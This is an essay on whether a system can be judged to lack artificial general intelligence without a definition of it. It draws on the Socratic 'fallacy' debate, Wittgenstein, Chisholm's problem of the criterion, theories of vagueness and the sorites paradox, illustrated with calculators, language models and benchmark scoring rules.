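# Judging that a hard-to-define capability is absent: the argument from clear negative cases

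## The argument and the terms it uses

General intelligence is competence across many kinds of task, including new ones. General intelligence in a machine is called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. People don't agree on a definition of general intelligence, but they often judge confidently that a particular system lacks it. A typical judgment is, "I cannot say exactly what general intelligence is, but a pocket calculator does not have it." The argument from clear negative cases is that we can judge a system to lack a capability nobody can fully define, because the system is clearly not an example of it.

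The calculator example comes from a comment that Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues published in *Nature* in February 2026, which the philosophy news site Daily Nous excerpts in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Chen and his colleagues concede that general intelligence has no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They still count people as clear examples of it and say that a calculator lacks it, despite its superhuman arithmetic. *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024), a post on the sceptics' blog The NESS, reasons in the same way. It says that defining what is not artificial general intelligence is perhaps easier, and that a chess computer doesn't qualify because its programmers built it for one task. Chen and his colleagues conclude that language models, the systems behind chatbots, have general intelligence, while the blogger concludes that they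 do not.

Set out step by step, the argument is this:

1. Some things plainly have general intelligence and others plainly lack it, wherever one draws the boundary within reason.
2. A person who has learned to use the term can recognise at least some of these plain cases without a definition.
3. The system in question is a plain case of lacking it.
4. Therefore the system lacks general intelligence.

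A few people reject step 1. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, says there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural". If she is right, a calculator lacks general intelligence, but so does everybody else, so the verdict doesn't distinguish calculators from people. Chen and his colleagues call this view coherent and set it aside. *Vagueness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supports step 2 by pointing out that language teachers check whether pupils understand a word by asking them to tell clear examples from clear non-examples. Most of the disagreement is over step 3. Hardly anyone disputes it for a calculator, but people do dispute it for language models, and accepting the other premises does not settle the matter.

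### Three routes to the negative verdict

People arrive at step 3 in different ways, often mixing them in a single sentence.

One is direct recognition, in which the judge looks at the case and sees that the term does not fit. The best-known example comes from a 1964 obscenity case, in which the American Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart declined to define hard-core pornography and doubted that he ever could. He then wrote "I know it when I see it" and added that the film before the court was "not that" (*Jacobellis v. Ohio (1964)*, First Amendment Encyclopedia). People tend to forget the second remark, which is his verdict that the term did not apply. Direct recognition assumes that the judge's grasp of the term is reliable for things of this sort.

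Another argument is that the system fails to meet a necessary condition, meaning something the capability requires. Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, describes a plausible view on which anything generally intelligent must be able to carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in novel situations and pursue them adaptively. On that view, a system without agency is not generally intelligent, even if nobody can list everything else that general intelligence requires. Chen and his colleagues reply that intelligence does not require autonomy, since an oracle that only answered questions could be intelligent. The argument assumes that the capability really does require the condition and that the system fails to meet it.

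The remaining way to judge that the capability is absent is to test for it. A tester gives the system tasks that require general intelligence and, if the system does badly, infers that it lacks the capability. This inference assumes that a system with the capability would have passed.

A calculator fails by every one of these standards, which is why it is an easy example, but other cases meet some standards and fail others. In the same discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raises the old example of an enormous look-up table that pairs every possible typed input with a suitable reply. Such a table would pass any test conducted by keyboard. Maudlin still judges it not in the least intelligent because of how it produces its answers, so anyone who agrees with him has reached a negative verdict without a failed test as evidence.

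### Conditions, cases and abilities

A definition in the strict sense gives conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. Being able to move through water is necessary for being able to swim, but it is not sufficient, since a person who can only wade also moves through water. A sufficient condition is one whose presence guarantees the capability. Having swum ten lengths unaided this morning is sufficient for being able to swim, but not necessary, since most people who can swim did not do so this morning. Showing that one well-established necessary condition is unmet is therefore enough to judge a capability absent, whereas judging it present by this method requires showing that a sufficient condition is met.

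Some terms may have no useful list of necessary conditions. Health is a plausible example. Doctors look at sleep, strength, appetite, blood pressure and freedom from pain, and a person can do poorly on any one of these and still be healthy overall. Philosophers call this kind of term a cluster term. It applies when enough of several features are present, though no single one is required. A patient in intensive care with failing kidneys is plainly not healthy, whatever the exact rule for "enough". If general intelligence is also a cluster term, a critic can show that a system lacks it by showing that almost all the features are missing, though one missing feature is not enough.

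*Vagueness* (Varzi 2003) gives Picasso as a clear positive case of baldness, also called a paradigm case, and the Count of Monte Cristo as a clear negative case. Between them are borderline cases, people to whom the term neither plainly applies nor plainly fails to apply, because neither the concept nor the way people use it fixes a number of hairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two sorts of borderline case. A boy may be a borderline case of obesity only relative to a method, as when his mother cannot tell by looking and so calculates his body mass index. He is an absolute borderline case if no method of inquiry could settle whether he is obese. A dispute about whether some machine is generally intelligent could involve either sort, and more testing would help only if the case is relative.

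Unlike baldness, an ability can be present without showing. Competence is the underlying capability, and performance is what a person or system does on a particular occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, because she is in no position to serve now. A good swimmer with cramp may try to swim and sink. This shows that she could not swim just then, but it shows little about whether she has the general ability.

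Tests also impose auxiliary demands, which are requirements other than the capability being measured. For example, a swimming test with instructions in Finnish will fail some excellent swimmers because they don't understand Finnish. Tests of machines can have the same problem. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that requires a system to explore unfamiliar environments and work out their goals. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software connecting the model to the test, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Anyone who concludes from the lower score that Astra lacks the capability would have to explain the higher one. It is also reasonable to worry that the extra software supplied part of the competence.

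### Why "human-level" is hard to define

Many people try to define general intelligence as human-level ability, meaning ability comparable to people's in breadth and depth. This definition is still hard to apply, because someone has to decide which tasks count, which people set the standard, and how far strength in one area makes up for weakness in another.

The set of tasks has shrunk over time. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the term originally covered anything a person could do, including making coffee or fixing a car. As robotics lagged behind computing, most of the field moved to tasks that a person could do at a computer, and more recently to the "economically valuable" ones among those. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) objects that definitions by breadth of task rely on a list that is never complete,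 however generous, and that "comparable to a competent human" has no settled meaning from one task to the next. Dropping the tasks that are hard for machines also looks suspiciously convenient. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, notes that Chen and his colleagues begin from the cognitive tasks that people can do and then treat a demand for bodily skills as bias in favour of humans.

The choice of which people to compare a system with varies just as much. Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a series of levels in 2023. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises the lowest level of AGI as equal to or slightly better than an unskilled human, and the highest as better than everyone. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a "well-educated adult" as its standard. A system could easily match an unskilled person but not a well-educated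 one, so two people might disagree about whether it is human-level while agreeing about what it can do.

Hendrycks and colleagues divide cognition into ten domains, leaving out physical skills, and add up the scores, with each domain worth 10%. GPT-5, a model from 2025, got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, none for storing new long-term memories, and 57% overall. A system could score 90% this way while being unable to retain anything new. However, Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the name AGI for a score of 100%, so at that threshold no strength makes up for any weakness. This rule is severe, since many educated adults would lose marks on some of the listed abilities, such as keeping a musical beat.

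*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) gives two scoring rules that show how much this choice matters. Let Π be a system's score, between 0 and 1, on a task drawn at random from some agreed range. One rule takes the average of Π. The other allows failure on a small share δ of the tasks and takes the highest θ for which the probability that Π ≥ θ is at least 1 − δ. Suppose the tasks are divided evenly among ten domains and δ is 5%. A system that scores 1 on every task in nine domains and 0 on every task in the tenth averages 0.9, but it scores 0 under the second rule because it fails a tenth of the tasks. A system that scores 0.7 on every task gets 0.7 under both rules. Which system is better overall therefore depends on the rule, and the term "human-level", as ordinarily used, doesn't specify one.

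Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI are undefined until somebody specifies the tasks, their distribution, the measure of performance and the resources allowed. If so, negative claims seem as undefined as positive ones. A defender of the argument can reply that a calculator does badly under any sensible choice of tasks, people and scoring rule, so nobody needs to make the choice before judging it. Step 1 needs the words "within reason" because a calculator would far outperform every human on a range of tasks made up entirely of long division. The defender's reply doesn't work for a system whose rank changes from one sensible choice to another.

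### How much the verdict claims

"It isn't generally intelligent" can express claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the system lacks the capability now. The NESS post, for example, denied in December 2024 that language models had achieved AGI, but its author allowed that he could be wrong and that they might be very close. Such a judgment does not carry over to models released later.

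A stronger claim is that systems of this kind cannot have the capability. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, writes that "current and foreseeable" generative models are not capable of it, because they depend on people for well-structured problems, for their architecture and for their training data. Whether or not he is right, his reason concerns how such models work, and a claim about a whole kind of system needs a reason of that sort. Observing what one system cannot do is weak support for such a claim. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, could not play even checkers. Deep Blue was a clear negative case. Yet the methods behind AlphaGo, a later program for the board game Go, also produced excellent chess and strong play at Atari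 video games. An observer who correctly judged that Deep Blue could play only chess would have been wrong to conclude that all game-playing programs are limited to one game.

The strongest claim is that no machine can be generally intelligent. Supporting it requires a premise about all machines, for example that general intelligence needs a living body. Examining a calculator, or any number of existing systems, cannot establish such a premise. Without a further premise, the argument from clear negative cases supports at most the weakest claim, that the system being judged lacks the capability now.

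Even that claim faces a serious challenge when it rests on tests. Many people who plainly have general intelligence would fail the tests that critics cite as evidence that machines lack it. The human-failure objection is that failing these tests therefore cannot show that a machine lacks general intelligence either.

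## Whether one must be able to define a term to judge a case

The argument from clear negative cases assumes that people can recognise clear cases without a definition. This conflicts with an old philosophical principle, the priority of definition, according to which nobody can know whether something has a quality, such as courage or beauty, without knowing what that quality is. If the principle holds for every term, someone who cannot define general intelligence does not know that a pocket calculator lacks it.

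### Socrates' demand for a definition

The principle comes from the dialogues that Plato wrote in the fourth century BC, usually with his teacher Socrates as the main speaker. In the *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets a religious expert, Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father for murder. A labourer had killed a servant, and the father tied him up and left him in a ditch while waiting for advice on what to do with him. The labourer died of cold and hunger. Euthyphro's relatives think the prosecution is impious because the accused is his father, but Euthyphro is certain that it is pious. Socrates asks him what piety is, and Euthyphro answers that it is doing what he is doing now. Socrates replies that he asked for the general idea that makes all pious acts pious, not for two or three examples. He wants to use that idea as "a standard to which I may look" when judging an action.

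Elsewhere, Socrates comes closer to claiming that nobody can judge without a standard, which goes further than wanting one. In the *Meno* (in English on Perseus), he says that he cannot know whether virtue is teachable because he does not know what virtue is, just as someone who has no idea who Meno is cannot know whether Meno is handsome or rich. In the *Hippias Major* (also on Perseus), he recalls an insolent man who asked how he knew which things were beautiful if he could not say what the beautiful was. Socrates had no answer and went away angry with himself. *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge* (Wolfsdorf, 2004) quotes a passage from the *Charmides* that is even closer to the question of an absent capability. After several failed attempts to define self-control, young Charmides says that he doesn't know whether he has it.

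Wolfsdorf separates two claims in these passages:

- Without knowing what F is, one cannot know whether any particular thing is an instance of F.
- Without knowing what F is, one cannot know what properties F itself has, such as whether virtue is teachable.

If the claim about instances applied to general intelligence, we could not know by direct recognition that a calculator lacks it. The claim about properties would be a problem for anyone who argues from a necessary condition, since "general intelligence requires autonomy" is a statement about general intelligence itself. But Wolfsdorf doubts that Socrates meant either claim to cover every term, because Socrates was interested in human virtue. Extending the claims to intelligence needs a separate defence.

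### Geach's objection

The British philosopher Peter Geach criticised Socrates' reasoning in a 1966 article on the *Euthyphro* and called the mistake he found there the Socratic fallacy. According to Geach, Socrates makes two assumptions:

- (A) If you know that you are correctly calling something "T", you must be able to give a general criterion for being T.
- (B) It is no use trying to arrive at the meaning of "T" by giving examples of things that are T.

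In *Examples in epistemology*, Burnyeat explains why (B) follows from (A). To build a definition from examples, one must know that at least some of them are genuine. By (A), nobody who lacks a general criterion knows this of any example, so a person without a definition has no known examples from which to build one. Burnyeat considers the possibility of knowing that some examples in a batch are genuine without knowing which. He replies that this knowledge would have to rest on a general principle about how examples relate to definitions.

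Suppose someone proposes that general intelligence is the ability to solve problems faster than an average adult. The obvious objection is that a calculator would then qualify, at least for arithmetic, which is absurd. But if (A) were true, a critic without a correct definition could not claim to know that this is absurd, and could not claim to know that people have general intelligence either.

Geach replies that (A) is false. We know "heaps of things" without being able to define the terms we use to express them, and a set of examples may explain a term better than a formal definition. Most people know that a trout is a fish and a sparrow is not, though few could give a definition of "fish" that a zoologist would accept. Geach still thinks that people who disagree need some common ground. They can agree broadly on the cases and look for a criterion that fits them, or they can agree on a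 criterion and apply it to a disputed case. If they agree on neither, they cannot tell whether they mean the same thing by the word. By this test, most disputes about machine intelligence are not futile, since nearly everyone involved accepts that people have general intelligence and calculators lack it.

The demand for definitions may also never end. In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates argues that a person who does not know what knowledge is does not know what carpentry is, because carpentry is knowledge of making things from wood. Burnyeat points out that Socrates cannot be relying on a rule that covers all terms, because if we must define every term in a definition before we can know anything by means of it, "no philosophical analysis can ever get started". For instance, before we could use a definition of general intelligence as competence across many kinds of task, we would have to define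 "competence" and "kind of task". At some point people have to rely on words they understand without having defined them.

### Whether Socrates held the principle

Scholars disagree about whether Geach described Socrates fairly. Gregory Vlastos and John Beversluis argue that Socrates did not hold the principle in most of the early dialogues. They concede that he holds it in the *Meno* and the *Hippias Major*, but regard these as transitional works in which Plato was changing his method. On their reading of the *Euthyphro*, an expert needs a definition to decide difficult cases, such as the prosecution of Euthyphro's father, but an ordinary person can know some uncontroversial cases without one. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith reach a similar view without dividing up the dialogues. They take Socrates to mean that one needs a definition to judge *in general* which things are F, so one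 could still know a few instances without it.

Hugh Benson and Wolfsdorf think that Socrates did hold the strong principle. Wolfsdorf argues from the *Hippias Major* that Socrates was judging ordinary speeches when the insolent man interrupted him, and that the insolent man is really Socrates. If Socrates had thought that he knew the ordinary cases, he could have said so and had no reason to be angry. Wolfsdorf also observes that Socrates challenges everyday judgments as readily as difficult ones. Most Greeks would have considered harming one's enemies plainly just, yet in the first book of the *Republic* Socrates argues that it is never just to harm anyone.

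The main evidence against Wolfsdorf is that Socrates sometimes claims to know things about ethics. Benson lists thirty-two such passages. Wolfsdorf rejects twenty-seven, either because they are not claims to knowledge or because they do not concern ethics. He accepts that the remaining five conflict with the principle, but notes that they come from other dialogues and says Plato included them for dramatic reasons. This is possible, but a defender of almost any interpretation could explain away an awkward passage in this way.

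On Vlastos and Beversluis's reading, Socrates could let someone who cannot define general intelligence say that she *knows* a calculator lacks it, and still require a definition before she claimed to know the same of a disputed system. On Benson and Wolfsdorf's reading, he would not let her claim knowledge even about the calculator, if the principle extends to intelligence. Neither reading shows whether such knowledge actually requires a definition, since Socrates could have held the principle and been wrong.

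Whatever Socrates believed, the example of harming one's enemies shows that a whole society can be confident about a supposedly plain case and still be mistaken. But it does not support the priority of definition. Socrates argued against the common verdict without a definition, since he ends the first book of the *Republic* saying that he does not know what justice is. People can criticise and correct judgments about cases by giving reasons that fall well short of a definition.

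### Knowing and justifiably believing

Prior (1998), in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, accepts that Plato held the principle but denies that it is a fallacy. His argument depends on the Greek word *epistēmē*, usually translated as "knowledge". On Prior's account, it has a stricter meaning than the everyday English word, because a person who has *epistēmē* must be able to explain what she knows. Without a general account of courage, she cannot have *epistēmē* that an act is courageous, but she can still have a true belief that it is.

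This reading makes (A) much less surprising and removes its link to (B). Wolfsdorf quotes Prior comparing the search for a definition to any other attempt at classification. The classifier starts with a set of supposed examples, looks for a general criterion, and then uses it to throw out the examples that do not belong. At the start she needs only "a reasonable amount of confidence" that some of the examples are genuine, and she does not have to know which ones. Burnyeat similarly holds that beliefs about examples let a Socratic discussion proceed sensibly, though he adds that examples cannot settle anything until a definition is available to justify them.

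On Prior's reading, someone who cannot define general intelligence should claim a justified belief that a calculator lacks it, not Platonic knowledge. She gives up very little by conceding this. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a calculator for a task needs a well-supported belief about what it can do, and hardly anyone who says "I know it isn't intelligent" is claiming to have a complete theory of intelligence.

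She might even have an explanation of the right sort. Prior allows that different claims call for different explanations. If someone asks how you know it is raining, you can answer that you see the rain through the window, without defining rain. He thinks piety and courage are different because people cannot learn what they are just by observing a few cases. General intelligence seems closer to courage than to rain in this respect. Even so, "it can do arithmetic and nothing else" does explain why a calculator lacks general intelligence, and anybody can check it.

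Wolfsdorf is not satisfied with Prior's defence. He says a scientist can derive a criterion from a sample that includes some mistakes, but only if most of the sample is genuine. Socrates never shows that he has such a sample, and he rarely looks for one. Wolfsdorf counts twenty-five proposed definitions in six dialogues and finds only one occasion, concerning courage in the *Laches*, when Socrates lists several examples and asks what they have in common. Socrates usually tests a definition against general premises, such as that courage is always beautiful, which his companions accept without being given an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works* also questions how his method could reach a firm result if its premises have no authority beyond the other speaker's agreement.

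This objection also applies to the argument from clear negative cases. However confident a judge is that a system lacks general intelligence, her confidence does not justify the verdict. She needs some reason to think her starting cases are sound. She has plenty of reasons for a calculator, including its design, its behaviour and the agreement of almost everyone who uses the term. There is no such agreement about a language model, and the other reasons are in dispute.

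### Explaining a word by examples

Prior traces Geach's view to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who discusses the word "game" in sections 66 to 75 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein asks the reader to look at different games, such as board games, card games and ball games, and see whether they all have something in common. Many involve winning and losing, but a child throwing a ball against a wall does not win or lose. Some require skill and others luck, and the skill in chess is not like the skill in tennis. Wittgenstein finds overlapping similarities, like those among members of a family, but no feature that all games share. In the terms of the opening section, "game" is a cluster term.

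People successfully teach the word "game" without defining it. Wittgenstein says that we would describe some games to the learner and add that these "and similar things" are called games. He insists that this is not a second-best substitute for a definition we are hiding or have forgotten. Nobody has drawn an exact boundary, although anyone can draw one for a special purpose. He imagines asking someone to teach the children a game, and the person teaches them to gamble with dice. The one who asked can truthfully say "I didn't mean that sort of game" without having thought of dice beforehand.

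In section 75, Wittgenstein asks what it is to know what a game is without being able to say it. He answers that this knowledge consists in the explanations a person can give. She can describe various games, show how to invent others like them, and say that she would hardly count this or that as a game. The last of these is a negative judgment, so on his view, withholding a word from things that plainly do not fit is part of understanding it. A speaker can do this without first acquiring a definition and deducing the exclusions from it. A few sections later, he compares knowing how people use the word "game" with knowing how a clarinet sounds, which a person can know perfectly well without being able to describe.

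Wittgenstein may also have held the more radical view that the only way to answer a question like "What is knowledge?" is to list cases. Burnyeat discusses a passage from *The Blue Book* that can be read this way, in which Wittgenstein complains that Socrates will not accept a list of cases of knowledge even as a preliminary answer. Burnyeat calls this view extreme and doubts that anyone could prove conclusively that no definition exists. The argument from clear negative cases does not depend on it, because people could use the term "general intelligence" correctly in plain cases before anyone had defined it, even if somebody later published a perfect definition.

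However, explaining a word by examples leaves it unclear how far the word extends, because "this and similar things" does not specify which similarities matter. A calculator resembles a person in so few relevant ways that people would hardly consider applying the word to it. A language model resembles a person in conversation but differs in body, history and how it learns. Two people who learned the word from the same examples could reasonably extend it differently.

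### Starting from cases or from criteria

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm described the general difficulty in *The Problem of the Criterion* (1973). Suppose you want to sort good apples from bad ones. You need a criterion to tell them apart, but to check that the criterion works, you need some apples you already know to be good or bad. Chisholm was writing about knowledge. He asked what we know and how to decide whether we know something, and each question seems to need an answer to the other first.

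Chisholm describes three responses. A sceptic says that because neither question can come first, we cannot answer either. A "methodist" starts with a criterion and accepts whatever verdicts it produces. A "particularist" starts with cases she is confident about and looks for a criterion that fits them. Chisholm was a particularist, and he objected that a methodist's criterion is a sweeping generalisation with nothing to support it, since she has not allowed herself any cases to test it on. He also admitted that his own approach begs the question against the sceptic, and thought that any approach would.

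The argument from clear negative cases is particularist. Most people who propose definitions of general intelligence reason the same way when a definition gives a clearly wrong result. If a scoring rule gave a calculator full marks, they would reject the rule rather than conclude that the calculator is generally intelligent. They are more confident about the case than about the rule, and it is hard to see what could make it rational to trust the rule more.

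Under particularism, errors in the starting cases can carry over into the criterion. Someone who starts out certain that no machine could be intelligent will choose a criterion that excludes machines, and will then take it to confirm her view. She can avoid this by starting only with cases that her opponents also accept. Both sides agree that a calculator is not intelligent, so she can use it to test a criterion, but she cannot assume her own verdict on the disputed machine.

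### The trouble with "I know it when I see it"

Potter Stewart judged the film before him without defining pornography, which is a simple example of particularism. Critics object that nobody else can check such a standard. If another judge decides the same film is pornography, the two have nothing further to appeal to, and a cinema owner cannot find out in advance whether showing a film is a crime.

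The Supreme Court later ran into this problem on a larger scale. From 1967 to 1973 it overturned obscenity convictions, usually without explanation, whenever at least five of the nine justices, each applying his own test, found that the material was not obscene. Justice William Brennan, dissenting in *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton* in 1973, complained that this practice gave legislatures and lower courts very little guidance. In *Miller v. California*, decided the same day, the majority replaced the practice with a three-part test.

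None of this shows that Stewart was wrong about the film. A person can judge correctly, and with good reason, without being able to prove it to a stranger. But a court owes the public grounds for trusting its verdict, and so does anyone whose judgment about a machine will affect other people. Even without a definition, others can make some checks. They can see whether several judges agree when asked separately, or whether one judge gives the same verdict on the same case a few months later. They can also ask for particular reasons, such as that the system can do only one kind of task. Agreement is reassuring when the judges have no shared bias, but people can also agree and be wrong, as the Greeks were about harming their enemies.

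### What definitions are still needed for

Socrates had a practical reason for wanting a standard. In the *Euthyphro* he points out that people can settle disagreements about number by calculating, and disagreements about size or weight by measuring or weighing. They quarrel over what is just or unjust because they have no similar procedure for it. He adds that they agree that wrongdoers deserve punishment but dispute "each separate act", in the translation on Perseus. Green (2023), in *The "Socratic Fallacy" and the Priority of Controversy*, argues that Socrates was mainly committed to a methodological rule of this kind about controversy, not to a theory about what anyone can know.

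Euthyphro's example of piety is the act in dispute, prosecuting his father for leaving a killer to die in a ditch. His relatives would agree that many other acts are pious or impious, but they can't settle this case from those examples. Similarly, people who disagree about whether language models are intelligent can't settle the question by agreeing that a calculator isn't. The philosopher Edward Feser's demand for a definition of intelligence therefore has some merit in that dispute, even though nobody needs a definition to judge the calculator.

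A definition would settle a disputed case only if both sides accepted it, and they might not. Burnyeat describes how the general Nicias, in the *Laches*, defines courage as knowledge of what to fear and what to dare. When someone objects that this excludes animals that everyone calls courageous, he answers that they are merely bold. A determined person can always protect a definition in this way, by rejecting the usual judgment about a case. The more obvious the case, the harder this is to accept, and few people would accept a definition of general intelligence that implied a calculator has it.

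## Clear negative cases of vague terms

A word is vague if it has borderline cases, as "child" does. Childhood doesn't end on any particular day, but we can be unsure whether a seventeen-year-old is a child and still be sure that a hundred-year-old man is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the film director Alfred Hitchcock's quip that all actors are children. Nobody takes it as a ruling on borderline cases, because adult actors are plainly not children.

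Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, describes the usual picture of a vague concept as a shadow with a blurred edge, beyond which some places are in full light. He warns that this picture soon becomes unstable, and philosophers disagree about what the blur consists of. Two theories of it, supervaluationism and epistemicism, give different explanations of how it can be sound to judge that a system lacks a capability with no agreed boundary.

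### Supervaluationism

In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, the philosopher Kit Fine (1975) invents a word to show how a meaning can settle some cases and leave others open. A number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13, and there are no other rules. So 40 is nice and 2 is not, but whether 14 is nice has no answer, because the rules don't cover it. A new rule could count 14 as nice or as not nice without contradicting anything already settled.

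Fine thinks that ordinary vague words have gaps of the same sort. A sharpening is a way of making a word more precise. It is admissible if it respects what the word already means, and complete if it leaves no case undecided. On Fine's theory, known as supervaluationism, a statement is true if it is true on every admissible complete sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and neither if the results vary. "Yul Brynner is bald" is true and "Mick Jagger is bald" is false. If Herbert has an amount of hair that makes it unclear whether he is bald, "Herbert is bald" is neither.

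"S lacks C" is true if S lacks C on every admissible sharpening of C. Fine describes this rule as "a sort of principle of non-pedantry", since people need not say exactly what they mean when the answer doesn't depend on it. A critic can therefore judge correctly without choosing a definition, provided every acceptable definition gives the same result.

Sharpenings must also respect connections between cases. If Herbert counts as bald, so does any man with fewer hairs. Similarly, if a system lacks general intelligence, so does any system that is worse in every relevant way. Someone who has established that one system lacks it needs no separate argument for these weaker systems.

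However, supervaluationists do not accept that a statement is false just because it isn't true. Suppose a critic shows that "this language model has general intelligence" is not true. The model might still be a borderline case, in which case "this language model lacks general intelligence" isn't true either. On Fine's theory, it is still true that the model either has general intelligence or lacks it, because every way of making the term completely precise puts the model on one side or the other. But the critic can't use this to infer that the model lacks general intelligence from the fact that nobody has shown that it has it.

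The theory also cannot convince someone who doubts the clear cases. Fine leaves "admissible" undefined, and in practice people decide which sharpenings are admissible partly by checking them against clear cases such as the calculator, much as Chisholm's particularist tests a criterion against particular cases. Supervaluationism explains how the verdict on the calculator can be true even though nobody can state the boundary, but it doesn't provide independent evidence for the verdict.

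Fine has since come to treat vagueness as a feature of how a word applies across a range of cases, not to any single case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 2020 version of this view challenges the possibility of a borderline case. That would change what we should say about Herbert, but it gives no obvious reason to doubt what we say about Mick Jagger.

### Epistemicism and margins for error

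Epistemicists hold that vague terms have sharp boundaries and that we cannot find out where they are. On this view, childhood ends on a particular day, and "S lacks C" is always either true or false. Timothy Williamson, a leading epistemicist, thinks that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but that we can't work out where the boundary falls because we cannot know all the facts about use or how they combine to fix the boundary.

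Williamson (2007), in *Knowledge within the Margin for Error*, defends his explanation of why we are ignorant about borderline cases. On his account, knowledge requires more than a lucky correct answer. Suppose that C depends on a single score, that the hidden boundary is at 50, and that a judge cannot reliably distinguish systems whose scores are within 5 points of each other. If she says that a system scoring 47 lacks C, she is right, but partly by luck, because she could easily have said the same about a system scoring 51, which has C. If a system scores 20, every system she might confuse with it also lacks C, so she can know that it lacks C. In this example, she can know that a system lacks C only if it scores below 45.

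For an epistemicist, a clear negative case is one that is on the negative side of a term's boundary and a safe distance from it. If a system is closer to the boundary than that, a critic who confidently judges that it lacks the capability may have a true belief that isn't knowledge.

Even epistemicists grant that hidden boundaries are hard to believe in, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) notes. Williamson's explanation has critics too. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that his reasoning for margins for error fails in some cases of inexact knowledge. Magidor and Kearns, in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, argue that people can have knowledge without meeting the safety condition he relies on. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, considers whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full".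 We don't want to answer yes or no, and he finds it natural to say that somebody who knew all the relevant facts wouldn't want to either. These objections concern why we can't judge borderline cases, and none suggests that we can't judge a clear case such as an almost empty glass.

Supervaluationism and epistemicism agree about calculators but differ about borderline systems. If a system S is a borderline case of having capability C, supervaluationists think "S lacks C" is neither true nor false, while epistemicists think it is one or the other but nobody can know which. On both views, nobody is in a position to assert that S lacks C.

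### An example with two abilities

Many capabilities depend on more than one ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue, for example, that intelligence has many dimensions. Suppose that C depends on just two abilities, each scored from 0 to 100. People haven't settled how much each ability matters, so a sharpening gives the first a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, and the second a weight of 1 − *w*. A system has C if the weighted average of its scores is at least 50.

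A system that scores 20 on the first ability and 30 on the second has an overall score of 20*w* + 30(1 − *w*), or 30 − 10*w*. This is never more than 30, so the system falls short under every weighting. We can therefore call it a clear negative case without choosing a weighting.

A system at (95, 10) has an overall score of 95*w* + 10(1 − *w*), or 10 + 85*w*. The score reaches 50 when *w* is 40/85, about 0.47, so the system fails under weightings below that and passes under the rest. The table compares both systems with a third at (52, 53).

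| System | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.25 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.75 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 30) | 30 | 27.5 | 25 | 22.5 | 20 |
| (95, 10) | 10 | 31.25 | 52.5 | 73.75 | 95 |
| (52, 53) | 53 | 52.75 | 52.5 | 52.25 | 52 |

Under equal weights, the systems at (95, 10) and (52, 53) both score 52.5 overall. But the second passes under every weighting, so it is a clear positive case, whereas the first passes only under some weightings.

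A weighted average lies between the lowest score and the highest. If every weighting is admissible, a system is therefore a clear negative case only when its highest score is below the threshold. A system with a mixture of high and low scores may not meet this condition.

An epistemicist reaches the same result by supposing that one weight is correct but people know it only roughly. If the correct weight is 0.45, the system at (95, 10) scores 48.25 and lacks C. A judge who can't tell 0.45 from 0.5 cannot know that the system lacks C, because at 0.5 it would have C. No mistake about the weight could affect her verdict on the system at (20, 30).

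A calculator is a clear negative case even though its abilities are as uneven as they could be, because general intelligence covers many abilities. Suppose there are ten, and a calculator scores 100 on arithmetic and 0 on the rest. With equal weights it scores 10. To reach 50, it would need arithmetic to carry half the total weight, which no reasonable sharpening allows. Now suppose another system scores 95 on six of the abilities and 10 on the other four. Its overall score is 10 + 85*w*, where *w* is the combined weight of the six strong abilities. Equal weights give it 61, but giving the four weak abilities 60% of the weight lowers its score to 44. Both weightings seem reasonable, so this system is not a clear negative case.

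All this assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. If C required at least 50 on each ability, the system at (95, 10) would plainly lack C. A critic who argues this way has to show that C has that requirement.

### Small improvements

Suppose engineers keep improving the system at (20, 30), adding a hundredth of a point to each ability at every step. No single step seems large enough to turn a system that plainly lacks C into one that doesn't. But after 7,000 steps the system is at (90, 100), which clearly passes under every weighting. If no step makes the difference, this system also plainly lacks C, which is absurd.

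This is a version of the sorites paradox, which is named after the Greek word for a heap and usually credited to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain to something that isn't a heap never seems to make it one, so it seems to follow that a million grains don't make a heap either. By the same reasoning, someone could start with a heap, remove one grain at a time, and conclude that a single grain is a heap. Likewise, someone could start with a person, take away a tiny amount of ability at a time, and conclude that a calculator has general intelligence.

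Few philosophers accept either conclusion. One exception was Peter Unger, who held in 1979 that words such as "heap" and "bald" apply to nothing. If the same is true of "general intelligence", then there is no such thing, which Alison Gopnik also believes for different reasons.

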